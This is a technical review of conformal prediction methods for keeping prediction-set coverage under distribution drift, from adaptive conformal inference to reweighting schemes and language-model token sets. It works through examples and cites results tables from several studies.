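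Angelopoulos and colleagues' conformal PID control, named after the controllers that keep machines at a set temperature or speed, has three parts. The first moves the threshold directly, raising it by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowering it by ηα after a hit, where η is again a step size. ACI is a special case of this rule in which the "score" is a rank among earlier scores. The second part adds a correction that is based on the sum of all past coverage errors and grows steeply if misses accumulate. The third is a separate forecasting model that predicts the next threshold from trends in the scores, so the sets can widen before the misses occur.

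For numerical forecasts, direct threshold tracking avoids infinite intervals because a finite number of misses can raise the threshold only by a finite amount. The advantage is smaller for a language model because both nonconformity scores described earlier are at most one, so any threshold of one or more admits the whole vocabulary.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) changes the calibration scores rather than the update rule. Standard online methods never revise a score once it is recorded. After a sudden change, the pool of scores therefore still includes large errors from before the forecasting model learned the new pattern, and these can keep the intervals wide long after the forecasts have improved. Jun and Ohn's method recomputes all past predictions and scores whenever a new case arrives.

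The table shows coverage and width from three tests with a target of 90%. Widths are comparable only within a test.

| Test | Method | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, autoregressive model | ACI | 89.9% | Median 0.406, mean infinite |
| | Conformal PID | 90.0% | Median 0.178, mean 0.177 |
| Daily time series, Prophet model | Split conformal on all past scores | 59.9% | Median 0.349 |
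| | Tuned ACI, 2022 version | 76.7% | Median 0.344 |
| | SAOCP | 86.7% | Median 0.349 |
| Simulated change in a linear relationship | ACI | 95.5% | Mean 4.13 |
| | ACI with retrospective adjustment | 90.5% | Mean 2.89 |

Demand in the electricity test was scaled to lie between 0 and 1. ACI's median interval spanned about 41% of that range and the PID method's about 18%, with almost identical coverage. The base forecast had not fully captured the daily cycle in electricity demand, and the PID method's extra forecasting model used that cycle to narrow the intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect such large gains only when the base forecast is imperfect. If the scores contain no predictable pattern, the extra model can add noise and make the sets larger.

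The same method also widened the intervals in a test on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, where the target was 80% coverage. The official combined forecast already met that target on average, with 82% coverage over the whole period. The PID version raised coverage to 86% and widened the average interval by 37%, from 625 deaths to 858. The benefit came in the worst weeks, during a ten-week stretch of the winter wave of 2020–21, when the official forecast missed eight times and the PID version missed three times.

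Better coverage does not always require a wider typical interval. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' results on 4,227 daily time series, SAOCP covered 27 percentage points more cases than split conformal prediction at the same median width, presumably because it widened the intervals when errors were large. However, a median does not reflect a minority of very wide intervals, and each series had only 120 test points. SAOCP also covered only 86% to 88% of cases in all six comparisons on hourly and daily data, below the 90% target, so its intervals were narrower partly because it missed slightly more often.

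Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested image classification, which is closer to the language-model case because the candidates form a finite list. They switched the images between clean and heavily corrupted every 500 steps. SAOCP and the simpler method its learners use stayed closest to 90% coverage, especially just after a switch. All the methods except split conformal prediction produced sets of similar size, but some were slower to enlarge them after a change and to shrink them afterwards.

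Jun and Ohn's intervals in the simulated test were 30% narrower than ACI's with the same forecasting model. That comparison overstates the gain, since ACI covered 95.5% of cases and some of its extra width produced coverage above the target. In their second simulation, which offers a fairer comparison, retrospective adjustment with SAOCP's update rule covered 90.9% with an average width of 2.27, while a competing method covered 90.5% with a width of 2.66. The competing method used a different forecasting model, so the 15% difference in width is not due to the adjustment alone.

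Recomputing past scores is practical for Jun and Ohn because they use only forecasting models with a shortcut formula for leaving out one case at a time. Language models have no such formula. After an update, an operator could do something similar by running stored prompts through the new model and replacing their scores, which would take one pass per stored prompt.

### Where would a language model get the correct answers?

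All of these tests used forecasting or image data. There appear to be very few, if any, published tests of online conformal methods on a stream of language-model answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on questions from unfamiliar subjects, but it reweights the calibration data instead of updating after each answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser's two remedies for changes in serving settings fix all their thresholds before deployment. It is therefore still an open question how wide ACI's sets would be on a real stream of prompts.

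ACI can be hard to apply in practice because it needs to know whether each set contained the correct output. A share-price forecast can be checked against the next day's price, but a chatbot's user may never find out whether an answer was right, and even a user who does has little reason to report it.

Graded questions are the simplest source of feedback. A tutoring system with an answer key can update after every exercise, and operators of other services could mix questions with known answers into their traffic. The guarantee then covers only the graded questions. If these are easier than the questions users ask, the working level will settle too high and the sets for real users will be too small.

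Accepted completions are easier to collect as feedback but less reliable. When a programmer ignores an autocomplete list and types something else, the typed text shows what the correct token was. When the programmer accepts a suggestion, the system records a hit, even if the suggestion later turns out to be a bug. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) steers the recorded error rate to the target α, so unnoticed errors push the true error rate above α. If half of all misses pass as hits, a recorded error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 20%. Every false hit also raises the working level, which makes the sets smaller than they should be.

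Labels may also arrive late, for example when a specialist reviews a medical answer the following week. In the COVID-19 forecasts, each death count became known four weeks after the prediction. Such a delay weakens ACI's guarantee. If each label arrives d answers late, up to d misses may still be unreported when the working level first drops below zero, and each lowers it further when its label arrives. With γ = 0.005, the limit on extra misses among the answers graded so far rises from 21 to 21 + d. The delay also widens the sets, because old misses keep enlarging them after they are large enough.

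*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a stricter setting, in which the system must choose at each step between returning a prediction set and asking for the correct answer. When it returns a set, it gets no feedback, not even whether the set was right. This resembles a service that can pass some questions to a human expert. The system can be unhelpful by returning large sets or by asking for help often, so reporting only set size would miss how often it asks.

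### Widening without any labels

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with the model's own uncertainty. They measure it by entropy, which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one candidate and highest when it spreads the probability evenly:

h = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

On image datasets, they found that higher average entropy went with a lower average probability for the correct label. Since correct labels with low probabilities are the ones that drop out of prediction sets, high entropy is a reason to make the sets larger. Their first method, ECP, works as follows:

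1. Calibrate a probability cut-off in the usual way, with labelled data.
2. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for each new, unlabelled case.
3. Find the value u that a share 1 − α of these entropies do not exceed.
4. Multiply every candidate's probability by u, or by 1 if u is smaller than 1, and return the candidates that reach the original cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.18 and u is 2, a candidate needs a probability of only 0.09 to enter the set. The sets can never be smaller than those of standard conformal prediction. Unlike ACI, ECP has no rule that produces a full set when misses accumulate. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, entropy measured with natural logarithms cannot exceed about 12.5, so the cut-off can fall by at most that factor. If the sets need to be wider than this limit allows, the method has no way to recover.

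A second method, EACP, reduces the extra width by also updating the model on the new, unlabeled data to lower the entropy of its predictions. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, EACP raised coverage further while keeping the sets moderate in size. The risk is that lowering entropy can make the model more confident in wrong answers.

Kasa and colleagues report that their methods nearly matched those that receive labels, and they acknowledge that the statistical guarantee is lost. In their experiments, which used image classifiers, coverage under ECP still fell short on the most severe shifts, such as extreme changes in contrast. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses ECP as a baseline and applies it to a fixed model with a whole batch of unlabelled cases. This form would also suit a language model whose weights the operator cannot change.

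This approach can fail when the temperature changes. In the earlier example with three answers, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 cut the set from three answers to one and reduced the model's entropy from 1.02 to 0.44. If all the new cases look like this one, u is below 1 and ECP leaves the cut-off unchanged, so the set stays too small. ECP needs entropy to rise before it widens the set, whereas ACI would widen it once labels revealed the misses.

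## What happens to set size when calibration examples are reweighted?

In reweighting, the operator keeps the old calibration cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new prompts, so that they largely determine the threshold. The old cases already have labels, so the operator needs no labels for the new prompts and no feedback on individual answers. The prediction sets get larger as fewer of the old cases carry substantial weight.

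### Weighting by the density ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out the method for a particular kind of drift. The mix of prompts changes, but the correct answers to any given prompt follow the same distribution as before. The weight of a prompt x is its density ratio w(x), which is how many times more common such prompts are among new cases than among calibration cases. The threshold for x is the smallest score t at which

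(total weight of calibration cases scoring t or less) ≥ (1 − α) × [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The last term is the new case's own weight. The score of its correct answer is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The weight therefore adds to the total on the right but never to the left side, however high t is. If every ratio is one, the rule reduces to the ordinary rank formula with its "+1".

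Suppose 90 of 100 calibration prompts are about general knowledge and 10 are about law, while half of the new prompts are about law. Each calibration example is weighted by its topic's share of new prompts divided by its share of calibration prompts, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for law and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for general knowledge. These weights add up to 100. Suppose also that the ten law cases have the ten highest scores. Ordinary calibration at α = 0.1 sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest of the law scores. With weighting, a new law prompt brings the total weight to 105, and the threshold must cover 90% of it, or 94.5. It can leave out only one law case, so it rises to the 99th smallest score.

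With the true density ratio, this method covers at least 1 − α of new cases. The guarantee fails if the answer to a question changes, as when an election replaces a head of government, or if new prompts include a topic that could never have appeared in the calibration data. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a parallel method for label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes and the weights come from answer frequencies instead.

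Unequal weights act like a smaller calibration set. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the law example, n_eff is 36, so 100 weighted cases are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using a quarter of them for calibration. On test data with an artificial shift, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one random split to the next. Coverage varied by the same amount when they used unweighted calibration with only n_eff cases on data without a shift, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. The weighted intervals were also longer than the intervals from this smaller unweighted sample, because the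 regression model was fitted to data from the old distribution.

### When one prompt outweighs the calibration data

The set is full when w(x) is so large that no finite threshold can reach the required total. At α = 0.1, this happens when w(x) exceeds one ninth of the combined calibration weight. Density ratios average one over the calibration distribution, so n cases have a combined weight of about n. Avoiding a full set for a prompt with ratio r therefore takes roughly 9r calibration cases.

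*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everyone else. Error bounds that scale with the largest ratio effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. That is too pessimistic for most cases, since n_eff falls by less than a quarter. But it is about right for a member of the small group, where avoiding a full set takes around 189 calibration cases instead of 9.

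In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), apart from a constant that cancels out. In the wing-noise test, two types of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0%. One, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

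Those data had five input variables, far fewer than it takes to describe a prompt. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, warn that estimates of the ratio may be inaccurate when inputs have many dimensions, and that this error carries over into coverage. They avoid estimating the whole ratio by using the fact that, for any function h, the average of w(x)h(x) over calibration inputs equals the plain average of h(x) over new inputs. This lets them fit a threshold that varies with the input, using labelled calibration cases and unlabelled new ones. They prove that coverage reaches the target up to a small error, and they report better results than earlier methods on several high-dimensional tasks, including one with crime statistics and one in image classification.

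### Fixed weights

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), the user gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, for example based on its age, without needing to know how the data have shifted. The new case always has a weight of 1. Ulmer and colleagues build their nearest-neighbour token sets on this method.

If the calibration weights add up to W, the infinite score has a share of 1/(W + 1). A finite threshold exists only if the calibration cases hold the remaining 1 − α:

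W/(W + 1) ≥ 1 − α, which means W ≥ (1 − α)/α

At α = 0.1, every set is full when W is below 9. For unweighted data the same formula gives the minimum number of calibration cases, and here each case counts only as much as its weight. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, discounting has this effect:

| Mean weight | Sum W | Share at the infinite score | Share of calibration weight the threshold must cover |
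|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 4.8% | 94.5% |
| 0.12 | 12 | 7.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.09 | 9 | 10.0% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 8 | 11.1% | Impossible, so the set is full |

Halving every weight barely changes the threshold. The prediction sets widen mostly as W approaches 9, where the threshold depends on the few highest scores.

A popular scheme for gradual drift multiplies the weight by a factor ρ for each step back in time. The total weight W never exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ), no matter how long the history is, so the sets can be smaller than the full set only if ρ is greater than 1 − α. Barber and colleagues used ρ = 0.99 with a 90% target, which limits W to 99. With a 99% target, the same ρ would always return the full set, however much calibration data there was.

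Fixed weights do not remove the whole effect of drift. The theorem allows coverage to fall below the target by a weighted sum of distances:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ [wᵢ/(W + 1)] × dᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when calibration case i and the new case swap places. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

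Suppose 50 recent calibration cases are each at a distance of 0.02 from the new case, and 50 old ones are each at a distance of 0.20. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 21.8 percentage points. Giving the old cases a weight of 0.1 lowers this limit to 7.1 points, but the threshold then has to cover 91.6% of the calibration weight instead of 90.9%. The reweighting is worthwhile here because plenty of recent cases remain. Setting all the weights to zero would eliminate the possible loss, but every prediction set would then include every possible answer.

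These limits are worst cases, and the actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. Distances between scores can be far smaller than distances between the raw data, because many changes in the inputs do not affect the model's errors. If the data are exchangeable, the distances are zero and fixed weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that this does not hold for weights that depend on the data, such as density ratios.

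They tested the method on simulated data and on electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Each cell in the table gives coverage and average interval width.

| Test | Equal weights | Recent scores weighted more | Model also refitted with more weight on recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
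| Gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the scores recovered most of the coverage lost to drift and widened the intervals by 7% to 15%, compared with 2% when there was no drift. Combining weighting with better forecasts gave the narrowest intervals under drift. For a language model, improving the forecasts would mean retraining on recent data, which changes the scores and requires a new calibration.

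### A version for prompts

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, which Lin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts density-ratio weighting to text. The method, DS-CP, works on a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain:

1. Turn every calibration prompt and every new prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together.
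2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart.
3. Use its probabilities to estimate a density ratio for each calibration prompt, and take that as the prompt's weight.
4. Compute the threshold with these weights, but give the infinite score a weight of λ instead of the new prompt's own ratio.
5. Apply this one threshold to the whole batch.

The embeddings make the ratio easier to estimate, but they still have hundreds of dimensions. After a large shift, a new prompt's estimated ratio can be far higher than that of any calibration prompt, and the new prompt's prediction set is then full. The fourth step is meant to prevent this. By default, λ equals the largest weight among the calibration prompts.

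In the earlier example, the weights add up to 100 and the largest is 5. Suppose a new prompt has an estimated ratio of 20. Under the original method, the infinite score gets 20/120, or 16.7%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% limit at α = 0.1, so the set is full. With λ = 5, the share is 5/105, or 4.8%, and the threshold stays finite.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with this λ, the share π of the infinite score satisfies

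1/(n_eff + 1) ≤ π ≤ 1/(√n_eff + 1)

At α = 0.1, every set in the batch is therefore still full if the effective sample size (n_eff) is below 9. The threshold is always finite if n_eff is at least 81. Between these values, whether it is finite depends on how the weights are spread. So DS-CP makes full sets less likely but does not rule them out. A set can also be full when the threshold is finite but close to the highest possible score.

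### Results on exam questions

Lin and colleagues used questions with six answer options from 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. They reused the stored outputs of 16 open models that Ye and colleagues had benchmarked in 2024, including models from the Llama-2, Falcon, Qwen and Yi families. These models are old by 2026 standards. The main test used the simple probability score and a 90% target throughout.

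With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well short of the 90% target on some subject pairs for every model, and for several models even the median pair was below it. DS-CP raised the median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below 90%, but its sets were generally larger. Lin and colleagues chart the sizes and call the increase modest, but don't give a figure for it. With only six options, adding even one to the average set would be a substantial drawback.

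The DS-CP paper also examines whether the method simply enlarges every set. Coverage rose most on the pairs where ordinary calibration had done worst and changed little where it was already adequate, which the paper takes as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because raising every threshold by the same amount could produce a similar pattern, since a pair with 75% coverage has more room to improve than one with 95%. The study compared DS-CP only with ordinary conformal prediction at the same α. A fairer test would run ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter α, chosen to give sets of the same average size as DS-CP. The 272 pairs are also not independent, because each subject appears in 32 of them.

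The appendix varies λ from zero to five times the largest weight, in six steps. Coverage rose or stayed level as λ increased, and the sets grew. Both trends follow from the formula, because a larger λ can only raise the threshold. Some pairs with a large shift missed the coverage target when λ was below the default. Raising λ above the default improved coverage little, and the sets grew quickly towards the full six options. At five times the default, every set is full when n_eff is below 45, compared with below 9 at the default. Lin and colleagues conclude that the default gives the best balance.

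The other choices mattered less. Three embedding models and three types of classifier gave similar coverage and set sizes, and the cumulative score showed the same pattern as the simple one. The extra computation was small enough for a laptop, although Lin and colleagues used stored outputs and so did not have to run the language models.

They warn that the larger sets are not a sign that the model has become more reliable. Reweighting doesn't change how the model ranks the options. If coverage rises from 80% to 90%, the additional correct answers are options that the earlier threshold excluded, and users also have more wrong options to sort through.

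### What the weight λ gives up

Density-ratio weighting covers at least 1 − α of cases if the ratio is correct and the answers to each prompt have not changed. Replacing the new prompt's ratio with λ loses that guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that DS-CP's coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of total variation distances between score distributions, which is the same form as the result for fixed weights. Their proof requires λ to be at least as large as every calibration weight.

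An operator needs labels to measure these distances, because they depend on how the correct answers to the new prompts score. Lin and colleagues offer a partial substitute by showing that, if score distributions change smoothly across the embedding space, the loss of coverage is at most a constant times the weighted average distance between the calibration embeddings and the new one. The operator can compute the distances between embeddings, but not the constant for the new domain. The smoothness assumption also may not hold, because a question and its negation can have similar embeddings but different correct answers.

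With the default λ, the threshold also fails to reflect one kind of severe shift. Suppose all the calibration prompts are about chemistry, all the new ones are about law, and the classifier gives every chemistry prompt the same weight of 0.01. Then λ is also 0.01, the scale cancels out, and the threshold is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. Only uneven weights increase the share of the infinite score under the default λ, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' statement that the procedure becomes more cautious when all the calibration weights are low. Under the original method, the new prompt's own large ratio would have produced a full set, which is useless as an answer but would let the user see that the calibration data are irrelevant.

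An operator who labels 100 of the new prompts can estimate coverage on them with a standard error of about three percentage points. With a few hundred labels, calibrating directly on the new domain becomes a realistic alternative to reweighting. DS-CP is most useful when prompts from the new domain are plentiful but labels are too expensive or slow to collect.

A batch of prompts may also be unavailable in advance. *CoFact*, a method for guaranteeing that a model's text is factual, updates its density-ratio estimates online as the prompts change.

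### Drift that leaves the prompts unchanged

Density ratios compare prompt distributions, so they cannot correct for a change in the model or its settings. When Doula and Mühlhäuser changed the temperature and numerical precision, the questions still came from the same distribution, so the true density ratio was one for every prompt. Reweighting would leave the threshold unchanged, and average coverage on MMLU-Pro would remain at about 64%.

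Continued training can change both the model and the prompts it receives. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng study models that keep training on new domains. They combine reweighting with the option to refuse an answer.

Fixed weights can help when an operator knows the date of a change, because the operator can give earlier cases less weight. However, the cases that keep their full weight must be scored under the new configuration. If the old cases have zero weight and α = 0.1, every prediction set includes all possible answers until nine labelled cases from the new configuration are available.

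## How does a set grow to the whole vocabulary?

A full prediction set contains six options on a six-option exam question, but in next-token prediction it contains every token the model can output, often more than 100,000. Most of a set's growth to that size happens over a tiny range of thresholds, because a language model gives almost all tokens very small probabilities.

### The long tail of the vocabulary

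Kotla and Kotla measured this tail for Gemma-2B on 2,000 reading-comprehension prompts. On average, the ten most likely tokens held about 85% of the probability and the hundred most likely about 96%. All the tokens beyond rank 1,000 together held 0.031%. Under the cumulative score, these averages imply roughly the following set sizes:

| Threshold | Tokens in the set | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
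| 0.85 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.96 | 100 | 0.04% |
| 0.9997 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 256,000 | 100% |

Raising the threshold by 0.11 grows the set from 10 tokens to 100, and raising it by another 0.04 grows the set to 1,000. The remaining 255,000 tokens enter over the last 0.0003 of the threshold's rise, because their average probability is about one in a billion.

The table is only an illustration, because it treats averages over many prompts as if they described one prompt, and real prompts vary a great deal. Kotla and Kotla's calibrated threshold of 0.9847 and average set size of 847 tokens both lie between the second and third rows.

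The reported figures also contradict each other. An average of 3,247 tokens reportedly had a probability above 0.00001. At least 2,247 of those must rank outside the top thousand, so the tokens outside the top thousand should hold at least 2.2% of the probability, about 70 times the reported 0.031%. If the token count is right, a threshold of 0.9997 can leave out at most 30 of those 3,247 tokens, so the set has more than 3,200 tokens instead of 1,000. The sizes in the table may be too small, but with either figure the set grows fastest when the threshold is just below one.

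Calibration produces such a threshold when too many correct tokens come from the tail. At α = 0.1, if more than one correct token in ten ranks beyond the first thousand, the threshold must be about 0.9997 or higher. The simple probability score behaves similarly. A threshold of 0.99999 admits every token with a probability of at least 0.00001, which would be about 3,250 tokens for Gemma-2B.

### Large sets without a higher threshold

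The set can also grow while the threshold stays the same. Nucleus sampling, a common way to generate text, uses the cumulative rule to draw the next token from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), this group may contain only one or two tokens when the model is confident, but it becomes large when the model is uncertain and can include rare tokens if the probability is spread smoothly.

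Suppose a change to the model leaves 95% of the probability on a few likely tokens and spreads the other 5% evenly over a vocabulary of 256,000. To reach a threshold of 0.96, the set must include a fifth of the vocabulary, or about 51,000 tokens, because it needs one of those five percentage points. A threshold of 0.99 would require 80% of the vocabulary. In the Gemma-2B averages, the 0.96 threshold gave a set of about 100 tokens.

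### A cycle of full sets under ACI

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) returns the full set when misses push its working level below zero. The worst case for ACI is a change after which the correct token always scores higher than every stored calibration score. No threshold taken from those scores can then admit it, so only a full set can be a hit. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the sequence is as follows:

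| Answers | Working level | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | Falls from 0.1000 to 0.0010 | Partial | 23 misses |
| 24–30 | Rises from −0.0035 to −0.0005 | Full | 7 hits |
| 31 | 0 | Partial | 1 miss |
| 32–40 | Rises from −0.0045 to −0.0005 | Full | 9 hits |
| 41 | 0 | Partial | 1 miss |

From answer 31 onwards, the pattern repeats every ten answers. Coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%, and nine of the ten sets contain the whole vocabulary. The remaining set contains every token that scores no higher than the largest stored score, which may be hundreds of tokens but never includes the correct one. The first 1,000 answers include 120 misses, and ACI's guarantee allows at most 121.

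The level below which sets become full depends on how the method computes its threshold. Gibbs and Candès use a quantile of the stored scores, so sets become full only when the level falls below zero. With the "+1" in the rank formula and 1,000 stored scores, sets become full below about 0.001. The "+1" therefore shifts the cycle to slightly higher levels but does not change its length.

A larger step size shortens the first run of misses, from 23 to 2 at γ = 0.1, but does not reduce the share of full sets. Every hit comes from a full set, so in the long run the share of full sets equals the coverage target. A stricter target raises that share, to 99 sets in 100 at α = 0.01.

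The pattern resembles the useless mix of full and empty sets that Bhatnagar and colleagues described. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version of that mix, the "trivial predictor", as a baseline for checking coverage measures.

Drift is rarely this extreme, but a milder version also produces many full sets. Let m be the share of correct tokens that score above every stored score. If m is no larger than α, ACI can reach its target with partial sets. If m is larger, every partial set has at least a probability m of missing. For the overall error rate to equal α, at most a share α/m of the sets can be partial:

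share of full sets ≥ 1 − α/m

At α = 0.1, at least half the sets must be full when m is 20%, and at least 80% when m is 50%.

Average coverage does not reveal any of this. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that all the misses occur among the sets that are not full, so their coverage is lower than the overall coverage. If overall coverage is 90% and half the sets are full, the other half cover 80% of their cases. If 80% of the sets are full, the rest cover 50%. In the ACI cycle, the sets that are not full cover none of their cases. An operator can detect the problem by recording how many sets are full and computing coverage separately for the others.

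### What fresh calibration scores change

The cycle lasts only while the stored scores are out of date. A moving window of recent scores, like the one Gibbs and Candès used for share prices, gradually replaces them.

Suppose the pool holds the latest 1,000 scores, and the score of each new correct token replaces the oldest one. After the change, the first 19 answers are still certain to be missed. By the twentieth, the working level is low enough, and the pool contains enough new scores, for the threshold to lie among the new scores, so a partial set can contain the correct token.

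If the new scores are stable, the level that gives 90% coverage is about 0.1 × k/1,000 when the pool contains k new scores. This level is about 0.01 after 100 answers and returns to 0.1 after 1,000. In the first few dozen answers, it is so close to zero that a single miss, which lowers the level by 0.0045, can cause a few full sets. Full sets become rarer as the level rises.

However, fresh scores do not improve the model's ranking. If more than one correct token in ten now ranks beyond the first thousand, the new threshold is again about 0.9997, and the sets hold a thousand tokens or more. The cycle can also continue if the drift never stops and each new correct token scores higher than all the earlier ones.

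Refreshing the pool requires the correct token to compute each new calibration score, while ACI uses only whether the set contained that token. When the set is the whole vocabulary, a hit is certain in advance, so it gives no information about what the new threshold should be.

### Full sets as a last resort

In tests on forecasts, the step size γ strongly affected how often ACI reached this extreme. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied ACI to stock returns, stock volatility and the daily popularity of a Google search term. At γ = 0.1, a moderate fraction of ACI's intervals were infinite. At γ = 0.008, none were, but coverage over shorter periods strayed further from the target.

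Their own method plans several steps ahead to choose each working level, weighing the width of the coming intervals against the expected misses. With a three-step plan, it produced almost no infinite intervals. Plans of seven to nine steps made the intervals only slightly shorter, but up to 5% or 6% of them were infinite on two datasets. The method still returns an infinite interval when its penalty for misses passes a fixed limit, because its coverage guarantee requires it.

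*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* gives a simpler rule for when to use the full set. The rule runs ordinary split conformal prediction with every past score in the calibration pool, and tracks how far the number of misses exceeds α times the number of answers. It returns the full set only when another miss would take this excess over a limit that grows with the number of answers. For example, a limit of 0.5√t allows 5 excess misses after 100 answers and 50 after 10,000. The rule also returns an empty set when another hit would leave too few misses.

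In simulations without drift, where the limit grew faster than √t, the rule almost never changed whether a set contained the correct value. It can help less in ACI's worst case, where every ordinary set misses until the new scores raise the threshold. Once the excess reaches the limit, the rule has to return full sets. The paper leaves open how to keep sets informative under drift while enforcing long-run coverage.

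### Conformal nucleus sampling

Early tests on language models produced sets close to the full vocabulary without any online updating. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, calibrated the cumulative threshold for OPT, a family of open models from 2022. The models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Their method sets a separate threshold for each level of entropy, the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability:

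1. Run the model over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and record its prediction at each of about 246,000 token positions.
2. Compute the cumulative score of the token that actually came next.
3. Sort the positions by entropy, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate a threshold for each group.
4. When generating text, calculate the entropy of each prediction and use the threshold of the matching group.

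Calibrating on all positions together required a threshold higher than the coverage target at every level tested. The set used by ordinary nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 therefore contained the next token in fewer than 90% of cases. The gap grew moderately with model size. It was largest at low entropy, where the models were most overconfident, often because they put too much probability on a few function words such as articles and prepositions.

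Tokens in the same sentence depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the calibration with one randomly chosen token per sentence, which largely removes this dependence, and got similar thresholds. They did not report set sizes, so their results do not show how many tokens the higher thresholds added.

### Calibrating on similar contexts

Ulmer and colleagues measured those sizes in 2024 and compared the entropy groups with a method of their own. They argued that two positions with the same entropy may have nothing else in common, and that calibration should instead use contexts similar to the current one. Their method works as follows:

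1. Run the model over calibration texts and store two things at each position: the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the context inside the model, and the score of the correct next token.
2. At each new step, find the 100 stored hidden states closest to the current one.
3. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance from the current state and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
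4. Calculate a weighted threshold from the neighbours' scores and return the most likely tokens up to the one that takes the total past it.

τ also determines when a set includes the whole vocabulary. A small τ gives distant neighbours almost no weight, and at α = 0.1 the threshold is infinite, so the set includes every token, whenever the 100 weights add to less than 9. A large τ avoids this but treats all neighbours almost equally. Ulmer and colleagues tuned τ on calibration data to bring coverage as close to 90% as possible.

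They tested two sizes of M2M100, a translation model from 2021, on German–English and Japanese–English. They also tested two OPT models, calibrated on Wikipedia and evaluated on web text. The coverage target was 90%. Each cell in the table gives coverage and the average share of the vocabulary in a set. The last column uses squared distance, and two other distance measures mostly gave similar results.

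| Test | Ordinary nucleus sampling | Entropy groups | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, M2M100 400M | 92.1%, 48% | 99.5%, 94% | 83.3%, 17% |
| German–English, M2M100 1.2B | 83.4%, 38% | 99.9%, 99% | 88.7%, 25% |
| Japanese–English, M2M100 400M | 92.6%, 54% | 99.5%, 96% | 84.7%, 18% |
| Japanese–English, M2M100 1.2B | 79.6%, 42% | 100.0%, 99% | 89.0%, 30% |
| Web text, OPT 350M | 89.1%, 5% | 99.1%, 90% | 94.3%, 17% |
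| Web text, OPT 1.3B | 89.5%, 5% | 99.1%, 88% | 95.4%, 20% |

The sets from the entropy groups were close to the full vocabulary in every test, far larger than 90% coverage required. On German–English, the smaller translation model reached 92.1% coverage with half the vocabulary and no calibration. On web text, ordinary nucleus sampling came within a percentage point of the target with 5% of the vocabulary.

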